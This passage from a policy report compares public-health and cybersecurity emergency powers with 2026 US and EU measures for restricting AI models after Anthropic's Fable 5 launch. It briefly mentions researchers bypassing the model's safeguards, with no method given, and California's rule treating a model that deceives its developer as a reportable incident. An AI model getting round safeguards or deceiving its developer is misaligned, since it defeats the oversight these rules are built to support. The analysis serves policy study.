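| Is the impact on public health serious? | Health workers are among the sick | At least four health workers had died |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause or the route of spread is unusual | The virus was a rare type of Ebola |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A patient has recently travelled abroad | Two patients had reached Uganda's capital |
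| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions before | Dozens of countries restricted travel over Ebola in 2014 |

Officials can answer these questions before they know the cause of an outbreak. Annex 2 even allows them to call the impact serious when they have found few or no human cases. The two-answer rule is a crude threshold for action that officials can apply without estimating a probability. The threshold is also low, which suits a measure with few consequences. WHO normally does not share a notification with other governments until it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is crossing borders.

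Under the amendments, a government that lacks the information to answer the four questions "should" keep WHO informed anyway, where the older text had only "may". The amendments also require officials to apply the four questions to any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from anyone, such as a charity or a local doctor, as well as from governments. WHO must assess the report, pass it to the government concerned and try to get confirmation before it acts. It may protect the source's identity only when it has a good reason, which could discourage a doctor who fears the authorities from reporting. Other countries provide a check, because they should tell WHO within 24 hours if they find an imported case.

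Under Article 10, the government then has 24 hours to reply and hand over whatever information it has. WHO must offer to help with the assessment. If the government refuses help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Before the amendments, it was only permitted to do so. The Regulations call the reply "verification", but it is much weaker than rerunning a test, because a government can deny that anyone is ill. The threat of sharing the report is WHO's main recourse if a government denies an outbreak.

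If officials had followed a rule like Article 10 for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, they would have had to tell the company what they had heard and give it a day to answer, instead of the 90 minutes that an Anthropic source described. WHO only has to try to get confirmation, so a government cannot block action by staying silent.

### Who declares an emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, risk spreading disease to other countries, and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government first. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The government may put its case to the committee but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The committee advises, but the Director-General makes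 the final decision.

An emergency declaration gives WHO little power. The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations, but countries may ignore them. A false alarm therefore does little direct harm. The greater harm comes from other governments, which may respond by closing their borders.

On 17 May 2026, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee, according to WHO (2026). Health officials in Ituri had only eight confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros acknowledged significant uncertainty about how many people were infected and how far the disease had spread.

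The reasoning was still good. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two patients with no apparent link to each other had turned up in Kampala within a day. Both facts suggested that the outbreak was larger than the confirmed count. Four days later the two countries had 85 confirmed cases, and the DRC had 746 suspected ones. The first announcement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital. A second test came back negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day, with a note showing the old wording and the new. The error did not undermine the decision, which rested on several other pieces of evidence.

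### Ebola in 2014

WHO was far slower in 2014. Ebola was spreading in West Africa by March, but the Director-General did not declare an emergency until 8 August. By May 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients in the outbreak, and experienced WHO staff had warned WHO long before August. WHO itself called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference in April. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts requested by WHO's governing board, called the delay unjustifiable. It found that staff warnings either did not reach senior leaders or did not impress them, and that leaders seemed to hope diplomacy would be enough.

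Some of the panel's reasons concern the evidence. Health services in the affected countries were weak, families hid cases, and organisations would not pool their data or agree on what counted as a case. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and stayed contained, so an expert in March could reasonably have expected the same of this one. That expectation became harder to justify as the virus spread through cities.

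WHO's leaders also hesitated because they did not want to challenge governments, some of which at first denied the outbreak. They worried that a declaration would damage poor economies, which the panel found understandable. Another reason was the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over the H1N1 flu in 2009. The panel's account of that criticism is some of the best evidence that a perceived false alarm can make officials slower the next time. But it comes from a review rather than a measurement, and the panel did not try to estimate how many weeks of delay the criticism caused.

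The panel also blamed WHO's all-or-nothing choice between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing, which left it no formal way to tell the world that an outbreak was worrying but still unclear. The panel suggested an intermediate alert. The 2024 amendments instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. The new level does not help officials who are unsure whether an outbreak warrants even the original emergency declaration.

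An earlier declaration would probably have helped in 2014. Money and staff arrived once governments took the danger seriously in the autumn, and the panel noted that the worst forecasts then did not come true. A separate review by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine agreed that the delay mattered. In Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015), Ashish Jha, a member of that review, called the delay WHO's "most egregious failure" and described the months between spring and August as precious. Nobody knows how many lives a declaration in April or May would have saved, because governments might not have responded to a smaller outbreak.

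### COVID-19 in January 2020

The Emergency Committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency until 30 January, eight days after the meeting began. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government from New Zealand and Liberia, later concluded that the outbreak in Wuhan had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. Tandon (2021) quotes that finding and reports the panel's view that the alert system was "too slow and too meek".

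Declaring the emergency eight days earlier could have mattered a lot, but only if the declaration had made countries act sooner. If infections were doubling every four days, for example, a country that acted eight days sooner would have started with a quarter as many cases. But many countries did very little after the declaration on 30 January, according to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021). Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's description of February 2020 as "a lost month". Governments that wasted four weeks after the declaration would probably have wasted the extra week too if the declaration had come earlier. The panel's side acknowledged that the world might still have ended up in the same position, Medical Xpress (2021) reports.

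Critics of WHO put more weight on its advice to countries. The Conversation's *Too late, already bolted* says that WHO was slow to warn that the virus passed between people, and that it opposed travel restrictions which might have slowed the spread if governments had imposed them sooner. If that is right, a declaration on 22 January with the same travel advice would have done less good than it could have. The argument is more persuasive for COVID-19 than for Ebola, because many people passed on COVID-19 before they felt ill. People with Ebola are not usually infectious until they have symptoms, so health workers can find them and trace their contacts.

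The eight-day delay was therefore an error, but probably a minor one. In terms of the decision rule, the possible loss was enormous and the alarm was likely to be right, but a declaration alone could have prevented only a small share of the loss. The panel also found that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures more forcefully in January. Stronger action in Wuhan that month would have prevented far more of the loss than an earlier declaration.

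### What a fast declaration achieved in 2026

The declaration for the Ituri outbreak came within three days of laboratory confirmation, so the outbreak is a rough test of what acting quickly can do. The declaration did not contain the disease, and by 17 November WHO (2026) was reporting more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

Much of the damage occurred before anyone raised the alarm. The first known patient probably fell ill on 25 April, and the laboratory did not confirm the virus until 14 May. WHO (2026) describes this as a four-week gap, though the dates it gives are 19 days apart. Other fevers in the area had similar symptoms, and laboratories had first tested for a more common type of Ebola, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). A negative result from a test for the wrong virus can be falsely reassuring. Deadlines for reporting and declaring do not help during this period, because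 officials do not yet know they have anything to report.

After the declaration, fighting kept health teams away from patients, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. On 21 May, staff were following up only 21% of listed contacts. Uganda, which had found its first imported case two days before the declaration, did much better and recorded no new cases between 16 July and the committee's August meeting. The comparison suggests that an alarm helps most where health workers can act on it, although Uganda also started with far fewer cases.

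An emergency declaration does not reliably bring supplies either. Experts said WHO's 2024 declaration over mpox had done little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to affected countries quickly, according to PBS News' *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*.

### Why governments hide outbreaks

A government that reports an outbreak can lose tourists, flights and exports within days, while most of the benefit of reporting goes to other countries. In 2014 more than 40 countries, nearly a quarter of WHO's members, went beyond its advice and imposed measures that seriously disrupted travel or trade. These measures hurt the affected economies and kept out medical staff and supplies. Very few of the countries that imposed them told WHO, and some did not explain themselves even when WHO asked.

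Article 43 of the Regulations is meant to limit such losses. A country may go further than WHO recommends, but only if a less restrictive measure would not give the protection it wants. If it turns travellers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. It must review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider the measure, and any country affected by it can request talks.

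Breaking these rules carries no penalty. The Ebola panel asked the expert committee reviewing the Regulations to examine sanctions, but Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued that the countries that had ignored the travel rules were unlikely to support sanctions. On this view, countries keep their borders open in exchange for honest reporting by the affected government and a good response from WHO. In 2014 the affected governments and WHO had both failed to do their part, so other countries saw little reason to do theirs. Even so, travel bans harm governments that do report honestly.

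The panel's other idea was insurance that would pay out to a country in a health emergency. This seems more promising than sanctions, because it would make up the loss directly without requiring anyone to punish a powerful state. The 2024 amendments create a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for their health systems, and they require WHO to work on fair access to medicines and vaccines during an emergency, but neither measure would compensate a government for a sudden loss of air travel.

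The 2026 Ebola outbreak showed that countries that report outbreaks openly are still poorly protected from travel restrictions. Tedros praised the DRC and Uganda for their frankness and told other countries not to restrict travel or trade, warning that closed borders push people onto unmonitored footpaths. The next day the United States announced restrictions on visitors from both countries and South Sudan, as Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reported. By the end of that week the United States had extended its entry ban to green card holders who had been in any of the three countries in the previous 21 days, according to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026).

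Canada and the United Arab Emirates also imposed entry bans. In The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*, a senior Ugandan health official complained that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". The complaint was fair, but Uganda had closed its own border with the DRC in May, also against WHO's advice. Governments evidently see the harm in a ban much more easily when it targets them. The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) includes a photograph of people at the closed crossing and reports that Tedros urged governments to reconsider.

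In June the US government pressed European countries to restrict travellers before the football World Cup. The European Union resisted, and a European Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence for extra border measures. But the Dutch airline KLM cancelled flights to and from Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, according to Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). The Regulations place duties on governments rather than airlines, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented the cancellations.

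AI developers face a similar choice. A company that tells the government about a flaw in its own model may lose the use of that model for weeks, while its competitors benefit from the warning and keep selling. Keeping early reports confidential would reduce that risk, as would requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that works. But Article 43 shows that such a requirement does little when nobody can enforce it.

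### Expiry and renewal

WHO's temporary recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but on paper they cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of member states) after the emergency declaration. For risks that persist, WHO can issue "standing recommendations" through a separate procedure, so long-term advice does not have to remain an emergency measure. The emergency itself has no fixed end date and continues until the Director-General decides that the event no longer fits the definition.

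In 2026 the deadline led WHO to revise its recommendations substantially. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) contains the recommendations of 22 May. The committee met again on 18 August, and within a week WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) gave groups of countries different advice according to their risk. By then the DRC's epidemic was growing fast, while Uganda had gone a month without a new case. WHO (2026) updated the recommendations again in late November to put more emphasis on security and research. Keeping the emergency in force was easy to justify, since WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 2,786 confirmed deaths by 26 August.

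The US public health emergency for COVID-19 was also set to expire after 90 days unless the health secretary renewed it. Secretaries under two presidents renewed it about a dozen times, so it lasted from January 2020 until May 2023.

This does not show that they abused the power. COVID-19 was still killing many Americans for much of that time, and ending an emergency on schedule while the danger continues would also be a failure. But the clause did not keep the emergency short. The secretary could renew it without a vote in Congress, and renewing it was easier than ending it. Patients and hospitals had come to rely on rules that depended on the emergency, such as wider Medicare payment for remote consultations. Ending it meant taking those benefits away or finding another legal basis for them, while renewing it for another 90 days changed nothing that most people would notice.

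An expiry clause means that somebody has to decide on a known date whether to extend an order. If the official who issued the order can extend it with a signature, the date is little more than a reminder. The clause is a stronger check if the official must publish new evidence or get another body's agreement. It also helps to have a permanent procedure ready for the parts of the order worth keeping, as WHO does with its standing recommendations.

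A two-week expiry clause in the June 2026 order would have run out on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the last controls. It would have saved little time, so it would have been useful mainly if officials had to give new reasons for a renewal.

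## Emergency directives and false alarms in cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, has a standing emergency power to order federal agencies to disconnect a program the same day, even if it only suspects a threat. The power covers only the government's own networks. (CISA is separate from CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models.) When CISA used the power over SolarWinds software in 2020 and Ivanti software in 2024, it already knew that attackers were exploiting the software, so those cases are more useful for learning how to run an emergency order than for deciding when to believe an alarm.

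### Who must obey, and what triggers an order

The power to issue emergency directives comes from 44 U.S.C. § 3553(h), as CISA's SolarWinds order, *ED 21-01*, explains. The secretary of homeland security may act on a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, flaw or incident that seriously endangers an agency's information security. Another law passes this authority to CISA's director, who can require agency heads to take any lawful action with the systems that hold their information. Civilian agencies must comply, but the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt.

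Such an order from CISA binds a private company only if the company runs a system or holds data for an agency. FedRAMP, the office that approves cloud services for government use, reminded providers of this during the Ivanti emergency in its *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024).

The statute, which govinfo publishes, also limits how officials use the power. They must state their reasons and how long the order will last, choose the least intrusive means that will secure the systems, and keep the order's duration as short as practicable. The original act, as it appears in the Cyber Policy Portal, requires them to report to Congress by 1 February each year on what they ordered. If an order would be too slow against an imminent threat, the secretary can use the government's own intrusion-prevention tools on agency networks instead. The export rule that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic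 in June 2026 sets no time limit.

CISA depends heavily on agencies to report honestly. The Government Accountability Office's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that DHS's compulsory directives had improved security, but that the department lacked a strategy for checking what agencies said they had done. From 2021 to 2026, CISA's main standing rule on software flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

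### SolarWinds in December 2020

Orion is a network management program made by SolarWinds. Hackers had got into the company's production process and hidden a back door in Orion, so customers installed it with the genuine software. On Sunday 13 December 2020, Reuters reported that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and a Commerce Department agency. SC Media reported that CISA issued its directive that evening. Agencies had to disconnect Orion immediately and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so.

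Disconnecting Orion was the only known remedy. It caused fairly little disruption, because Orion monitors a network but the network can run without it. Staff could see less of what was happening on their systems, which is uncomfortable during a break-in, but the public could still use government services.

CISA required agencies with the right skills to do two things before disconnecting: copy the contents of each machine's memory, which disappear when the machine loses power, and search their stored network traffic for signs of intruders. Agencies without those skills had to skip this step. Officials who suspend an AI model could similarly order the developer to preserve the model's usage logs and keep a copy running for testers.

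The first order covered more versions of Orion than it needed to. Five days later CISA listed five versions that contained the back door and cleared all the others, including the newest version in the original range. Nobody could have identified the affected versions so precisely on the Sunday night of the order. Agencies could keep using clean versions if they installed an update, which the NSA examined to make sure that the malicious code was gone. For those versions, the shutdown had been a brief false positive.

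In January 2021 CISA divided networks by what investigators had found on them. If the back door had only signalled to the hackers, the agency could rebuild Orion after a forensic investigation. If the hackers had done more, the agency had to keep Orion off until it had consulted CISA. In April CISA gave agencies with networks in the second group until 16 July to remove the intruders.

In terms of the decision rule, shutting down Orion could prevent only part of the loss. CISA had evidence that the same hackers, whom the government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had also got into networks by other routes. Hackers who had already created an account on a network no longer needed Orion. This is why most of CISA's later guidance is about finding intruders rather than about Orion.

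The directive had no end date and was to last until every agency had installed the patch or CISA ended it some other way. CISA did not close it until January 2026, so it remained legally in force for five years, long after it had served its practical purpose.

### Ivanti in January 2024

Ivanti's Connect Secure and Policy Secure are gateways that control who can connect to an organisation's network. On 10 January 2024 the company disclosed two flaws that together let an attacker take over a gateway. Ivanti had a temporary fix but no patch. CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024) became stricter over the next few weeks.

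| Date of order | What CISA knew | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Several groups were attacking the gateways | Install the temporary fix by 22 January and run a tool that looks for tampering |
| 31 January | Some attackers had got round the fix and the detection methods | Disconnect every gateway by the end of 2 February, and rebuild it before using it again |
| 9 February | Ivanti had reported another flaw | Install a further update by 12 February on gateways already back in use |

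CISA learned that the mild measure was not working. It was no more certain than before that the alarm was right, because it had known about widespread attacks from the start. A restriction that stops most attacks in the first week may stop very few in the third, once attackers have adapted, and this strengthens the case for a harsher one even if the danger is no greater. The harsher measure had also become easier to reverse. Ivanti released its first patches on 31 January, so an agency that disconnected a gateway could rebuild it and reconnect. Twelve days earlier, it would have had to wait for a patch without knowing how long that would take.

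The January 19 order already required agencies to remove any gateway that showed signs of tampering. This was a sensible way to limit disruption, but it relied on the tool to detect the tampering, and by the end of the month some attackers had found ways to evade such checks. A clean result was now weak evidence that a gateway was secure, so CISA had little choice but to treat every gateway as suspect. Anthropic faced a similar situation with Claude Opus 4, when its tests could no longer show that the model was safe.

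Disconnecting everything on 19 January might have been better, since some intruders probably got in during the two weeks before the disconnection deadline, but CISA has not published a count that would settle the question. Starting with the temporary fix seems reasonable, because it looked adequate at the time and many officials presumably relied on the gateways to work remotely. The twelve-day wait to replace the fix is harder to judge without knowing when CISA first heard that attackers had bypassed it.

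CISA also accepted some risk when it let agencies put gateways back into service. Agencies first had to reset each gateway to its factory settings, rebuild it, and replace its passwords and keys. By 4 March CISA was warning that a sophisticated attacker might keep access after a factory reset, and an agency could rule this out only by giving up the product. CISA still kept the reset as the standard way to return a gateway to service.

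Unlike Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, both directives included a published list of steps that would get a product back into use. An agency could complete the steps and reconnect. Anthropic heard two different conditions in two days and had no power to meet one of them.

### Ten closures and a permanent rule

In January 2026 CISA closed ten emergency directives dating from 2019 to 2024, the most it had ever closed at once, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. The SolarWinds directive was among them, but TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* does not list the Ivanti one.

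Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* explains that agencies had either finished the work the directives required or now had to do it under Binding Operational Directive 22-01, a standing order from November 2021. Under that order, CISA kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using and set a deadline for fixing each one. CISA no longer needed a new emergency order every time attackers found a way into a common product.

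On 10 June 2026 CISA updated this system with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) says that agencies should fix high-risk flaws fast and may fix lower-risk ones later. CyberScoop explains that the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets. If it meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that an agency that cannot fix a flaw in time can disable the product or take it off the internet. Satter adds that CISA shortened the deadline partly because hackers were using AI.

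CISA issued this rule the day after Fable 5 went on sale and two days before the Commerce Department's order against it. Officials in both departments were worried about AI-assisted hacking. CISA published general criteria and gave agencies 180 days to meet the new deadlines, while the Commerce Department wrote privately to one company and demanded immediate compliance. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commerce Department, which thought it was facing an emergency that weekend, but unlike CISA it had no standing criteria to apply.

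CISA still needs its emergency power because a catalogue of known flaws will not cover every emergency. The SolarWinds emergency, for example, began with a back door that hackers had planted in a trusted product, and on the first night there was nothing to patch.

### The Illinois water pump

On 8 November 2011 an employee of a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, noticed problems with the computer system that controlled its pumps, one of which had burned out. A computer repair company found a connection from a Russian internet address in the system's logs and concluded that someone had hacked in. Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011) quotes the resulting report by the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which also mentioned minor glitches over the previous two or three months.

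The centre circulated its report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", on 10 November, and federal specialists in industrial control systems heard about it six days later. By 18 November the story was public, and Krebs on Security (2011), a security news site, reported that the attack might have destroyed a pump and seemed to be part of a larger break-in at an American software company. A Homeland Security official was already playing down the incident.

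The federal specialists analysed the log, then sent a team to interview staff and inspect the equipment. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, states that the specialists and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or malicious traffic from abroad. It says the Illinois report was based on "raw, unconfirmed data". The water district's customers had not noticed any problems with their service.

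The connection from Russia was real. Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who had helped set up the control system, had logged in while on holiday there five months before the pump failed. According to the Associated Press (2011), investigators assumed that somebody had stolen his password, and nobody phoned him to ask. Mimlitz later told the Wired blog Threat Level that one call would have cleared it up.

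The investigators therefore had the name of the one person who could explain the login, but they treated it as evidence of theft. The five-month gap should also have made them doubt that a hacker was responsible, since pumps often burn out and a hacker who wanted to destroy one would have had little reason to wait until the autumn. A foreign login is less suspicious once one considers how many harmless logins look the same.

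Mimlitz had helped to build the system and so had an interest in denying that it was hacked, which meant investigators could not simply have trusted a denial. But a passport stamp would have shown whether Mimlitz was in Russia on the right day. Officials who receive a capability alarm can likewise ask the developer for its explanation first, and then for the logs that would confirm it.

The Illinois false alarm did little damage because federal officials investigated it without ordering other water companies to disconnect their pumps, though the contractor and the water district had an unpleasant two weeks. If CISA's later powers had existed then and had covered water companies, a nervous official could have ordered a nationwide shutdown of remote access because one contractor logged in while on holiday.

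### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers were preparing to fix two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web. The developers planned to publish the fix on 21 October at 14:00 UTC, but news of the flaws spread before then.

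OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes what reached the security company's decoy servers, set up to attract attackers. The earliest apparent attempt to use the flaws arrived about 16 hours before the fix. Amazon later traced one attempt back to 17 October, according to Tsai's roundup, *PHP2Shell* (2026). OffSeq's decoys were too simple for an attack to succeed, so they could record attempts but could not show whether the attackers had a working method.

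Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline that week (Greig (2026), *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access (Irei (2026), *PHP2Shell postmortem*). On the day of the fix, CISA urged everyone to install it immediately but said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws (gHale (2026), *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). Some website owners tried switching off certain upload features until the fix was ready, but a PHP developer warned that only the update would protect them.

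Several days of confusion followed. On 23 October the security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later. Another company, Sophos, also retracted a report of a successful attack. A correct alarm can evidently lead to false reports, because every security company is looking for the first victim and can mistake an ordinary break-in that week for an attack using the flaws.

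On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported better evidence. A Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had watched attackers take control of a decoy server 35 times, though Karimi had set it up in a way that made the attack easier. The security company Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive said worked on servers with ordinary settings, and had kept it private. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation.

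That evening CISA added the flaws to its catalogue and gave federal agencies until Thursday to fix them. It would not tell Greig whether any attack had succeeded, and pointed to its rules, which count a failed attempt as "active exploitation". This is a very low bar, since any famous flaw will attract attempts within hours. It is reasonable for an order to install an update, which most agencies should have done already, but it would be far too low for an order to shut something down. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that by 28 October an expert at the security company Expel was describing one set of evidence as "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks.

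Irei asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. Rushing to update was not an overreaction, because the flaws were real, skilled people had built working attacks within days, and the update was free. The decision to close websites is harder to judge, because it depends on what each owner had to lose. As an invented example, suppose that closing a site until the fix arrived cost its owner $10,000, and that a break-in would have cost $1m. Closing was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours was above 1%. For a hospital that stood to lose $100m in a leak of patient records, the same closure was worthwhile if the chance was above 0.01%. For a restaurant whose site held only a menu, closing was probably never worthwhile.

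The owners who went offline before the fix also knew roughly how long they would be down, because PHP's developers had announced the hour of its release. A few hours offline with a known end is a much smaller sacrifice than a shutdown "until further notice".

The lack of mass attacks is probably due more to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws reliably on many different servers than to the fast response. Of 42 million PHP services visible on the internet, just over 10 million had installed the fix by 27 October, so roughly three-quarters had not, though firewalls may have protected some of those. The flaws could become easier to exploit if somebody publishes a better method, and Greig reports that experts are worried about millions of sites running versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them. The alarm was correct about the flaws but, as of late October, too pessimistic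 about how quickly criminals could use them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Software engineers can usually settle whether a flaw is real. A given version of PHP contains the same code on every machine, so anyone can install it and try the attack. An AI model, by contrast, may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer can change the model or its filters overnight. Checking software can still be slow. Independent experts did not find ways to exploit the PHP flaws until about 25 October, four days after the fix came out, and a test on one decoy server still did not show that the attack would work widely.

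The larger difference is what counts as a repair. Updating PHP removes the flaws. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the technique that Amazon had reported, but the underlying model kept all its capabilities, and another wording might get past the filter. CISA could tell agencies to reconnect Orion once the NSA had checked that the back door was gone. Nobody can give the same assurance about a jailbreak, so an order that lasts until the developer has fixed the problem may last indefinitely. Software flaws also have an established severity scale, on which PHP's developers rated these 9.2 out of 10, while scoring for jailbreaks is still new.

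AI is easier to fix than PHP in one respect. PHP's developers could publish an update but could not install it on other people's servers. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on machines it controls, so a new filter applies to every user at once. AI models whose weights are already public are more like the old versions of PHP that nobody will ever update.

CISA's orders also protect the people who have to obey them. An agency that disconnects a faulty gateway makes its own systems safer, as does a shopkeeper who updates a website, which is why so many people acted in October without an order. Restricting an AI model mainly protects other people from what some of its users might do. An attacker who has found a useful jailbreak will not stop using it on CISA's recommendation, so a government that wants to prevent that harm has to restrict the supplier, which also cuts off honest users.

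A government also has more reason to be careful when its orders disrupt its own work. If CISA disconnects a product that agencies need, other officials will complain the same day and can explain exactly what has stopped working. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, the restriction mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers, many of them abroad. A law giving officials CISA's powers over private AI developers would let them act as quickly as CISA but without this restraint, so it would need to supply another, such as a quick appeal or compensation for a developer that had done nothing wrong.

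## Standing rules for AI emergencies

CISA's emergency power has written limits on who may use it, on what suspicion, and for how long. The United States has nothing similar for private AI developers. Since June 2026, the White House, members of Congress and California's governor have each put forward parts of such a system. The European Union has a complete but slow procedure in force. The table shows the rules and proposals as of early December 2026.

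| Rule or proposal | Trigger and evidence | Who decides | Measures | Review and expiry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | A model passes a classified test of cyber ability | Director of the NSA | Voluntary government access before release | Access lasts up to 30 days, no appeal | In force |
| US framework, August 2026 | A closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither defined | Officials from several agencies | Testing, secure storage, choice of early users | 30 days, other terms secret | Voluntary |
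| US shutdown bill, July 2026 | A system that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm" | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown | Unclear | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | "Serious and immediate danger", evidence undefined | Unclear | Order to stop a model, fines | Unclear | Outline only |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | An "emergency", evidence undefined | The state | Immediate shutdown | Unclear | Not law |
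| California's SB 53 | Serious harm, or a model that deceives its developer | Developer reports, attorney general enforces | Reports only | Report due in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Reasoned suspicion of a concrete risk at EU level | European Commission | Information requests, testing, fixes, restriction, recall | Hearing and court review, no set expiry | Powers in force since August 2026 |

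### Voluntary review before release

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot appeal under it.

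Just Security noted that the order doesn't specify what the 30 days are for, though press reports suggest that officials would look for weaknesses before the public gets the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could slip through if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The length of the review seems the least worrying of these. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to confirm that Astra was dangerous, although its staff knew the model far better than a government tester would.

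A more serious limitation is that the review ends when the model goes on sale. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards after the launch, despite thousands of hours of testing beforehand. The order contains no steps for officials who hear about a danger in a model already in use, a situation they faced ten days after the president signed it.

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to it. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, and only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own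 employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

Leaving out open models is hard to justify. Nobody can retrieve published weights, so a check before release is most useful for the models the framework excludes. American developers should not be exempt just because an American framework would not bind Chinese ones.

The White House has also kept the framework secret. An official told Axios that unclassified information was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may also share a model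 with a foreign government. Companies that attended the August meeting were working from memory because officials did not let them photograph the document.

Classifying the test itself makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Keeping the procedure secret has no such benefit. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a frontier model amounts to "you know what I mean". A large company with contacts in Washington can probably find out what officials mean, but a small company without them cannot.

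Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the release of GPT-5.6. The government requested a limited launch in June, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". OpenAI launched the model widely only after the administration had given it what Axios called the green light in July. The think tank opposes the administration politically, but the sequence of events supports its claim. OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best model offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

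### Duties to report incidents

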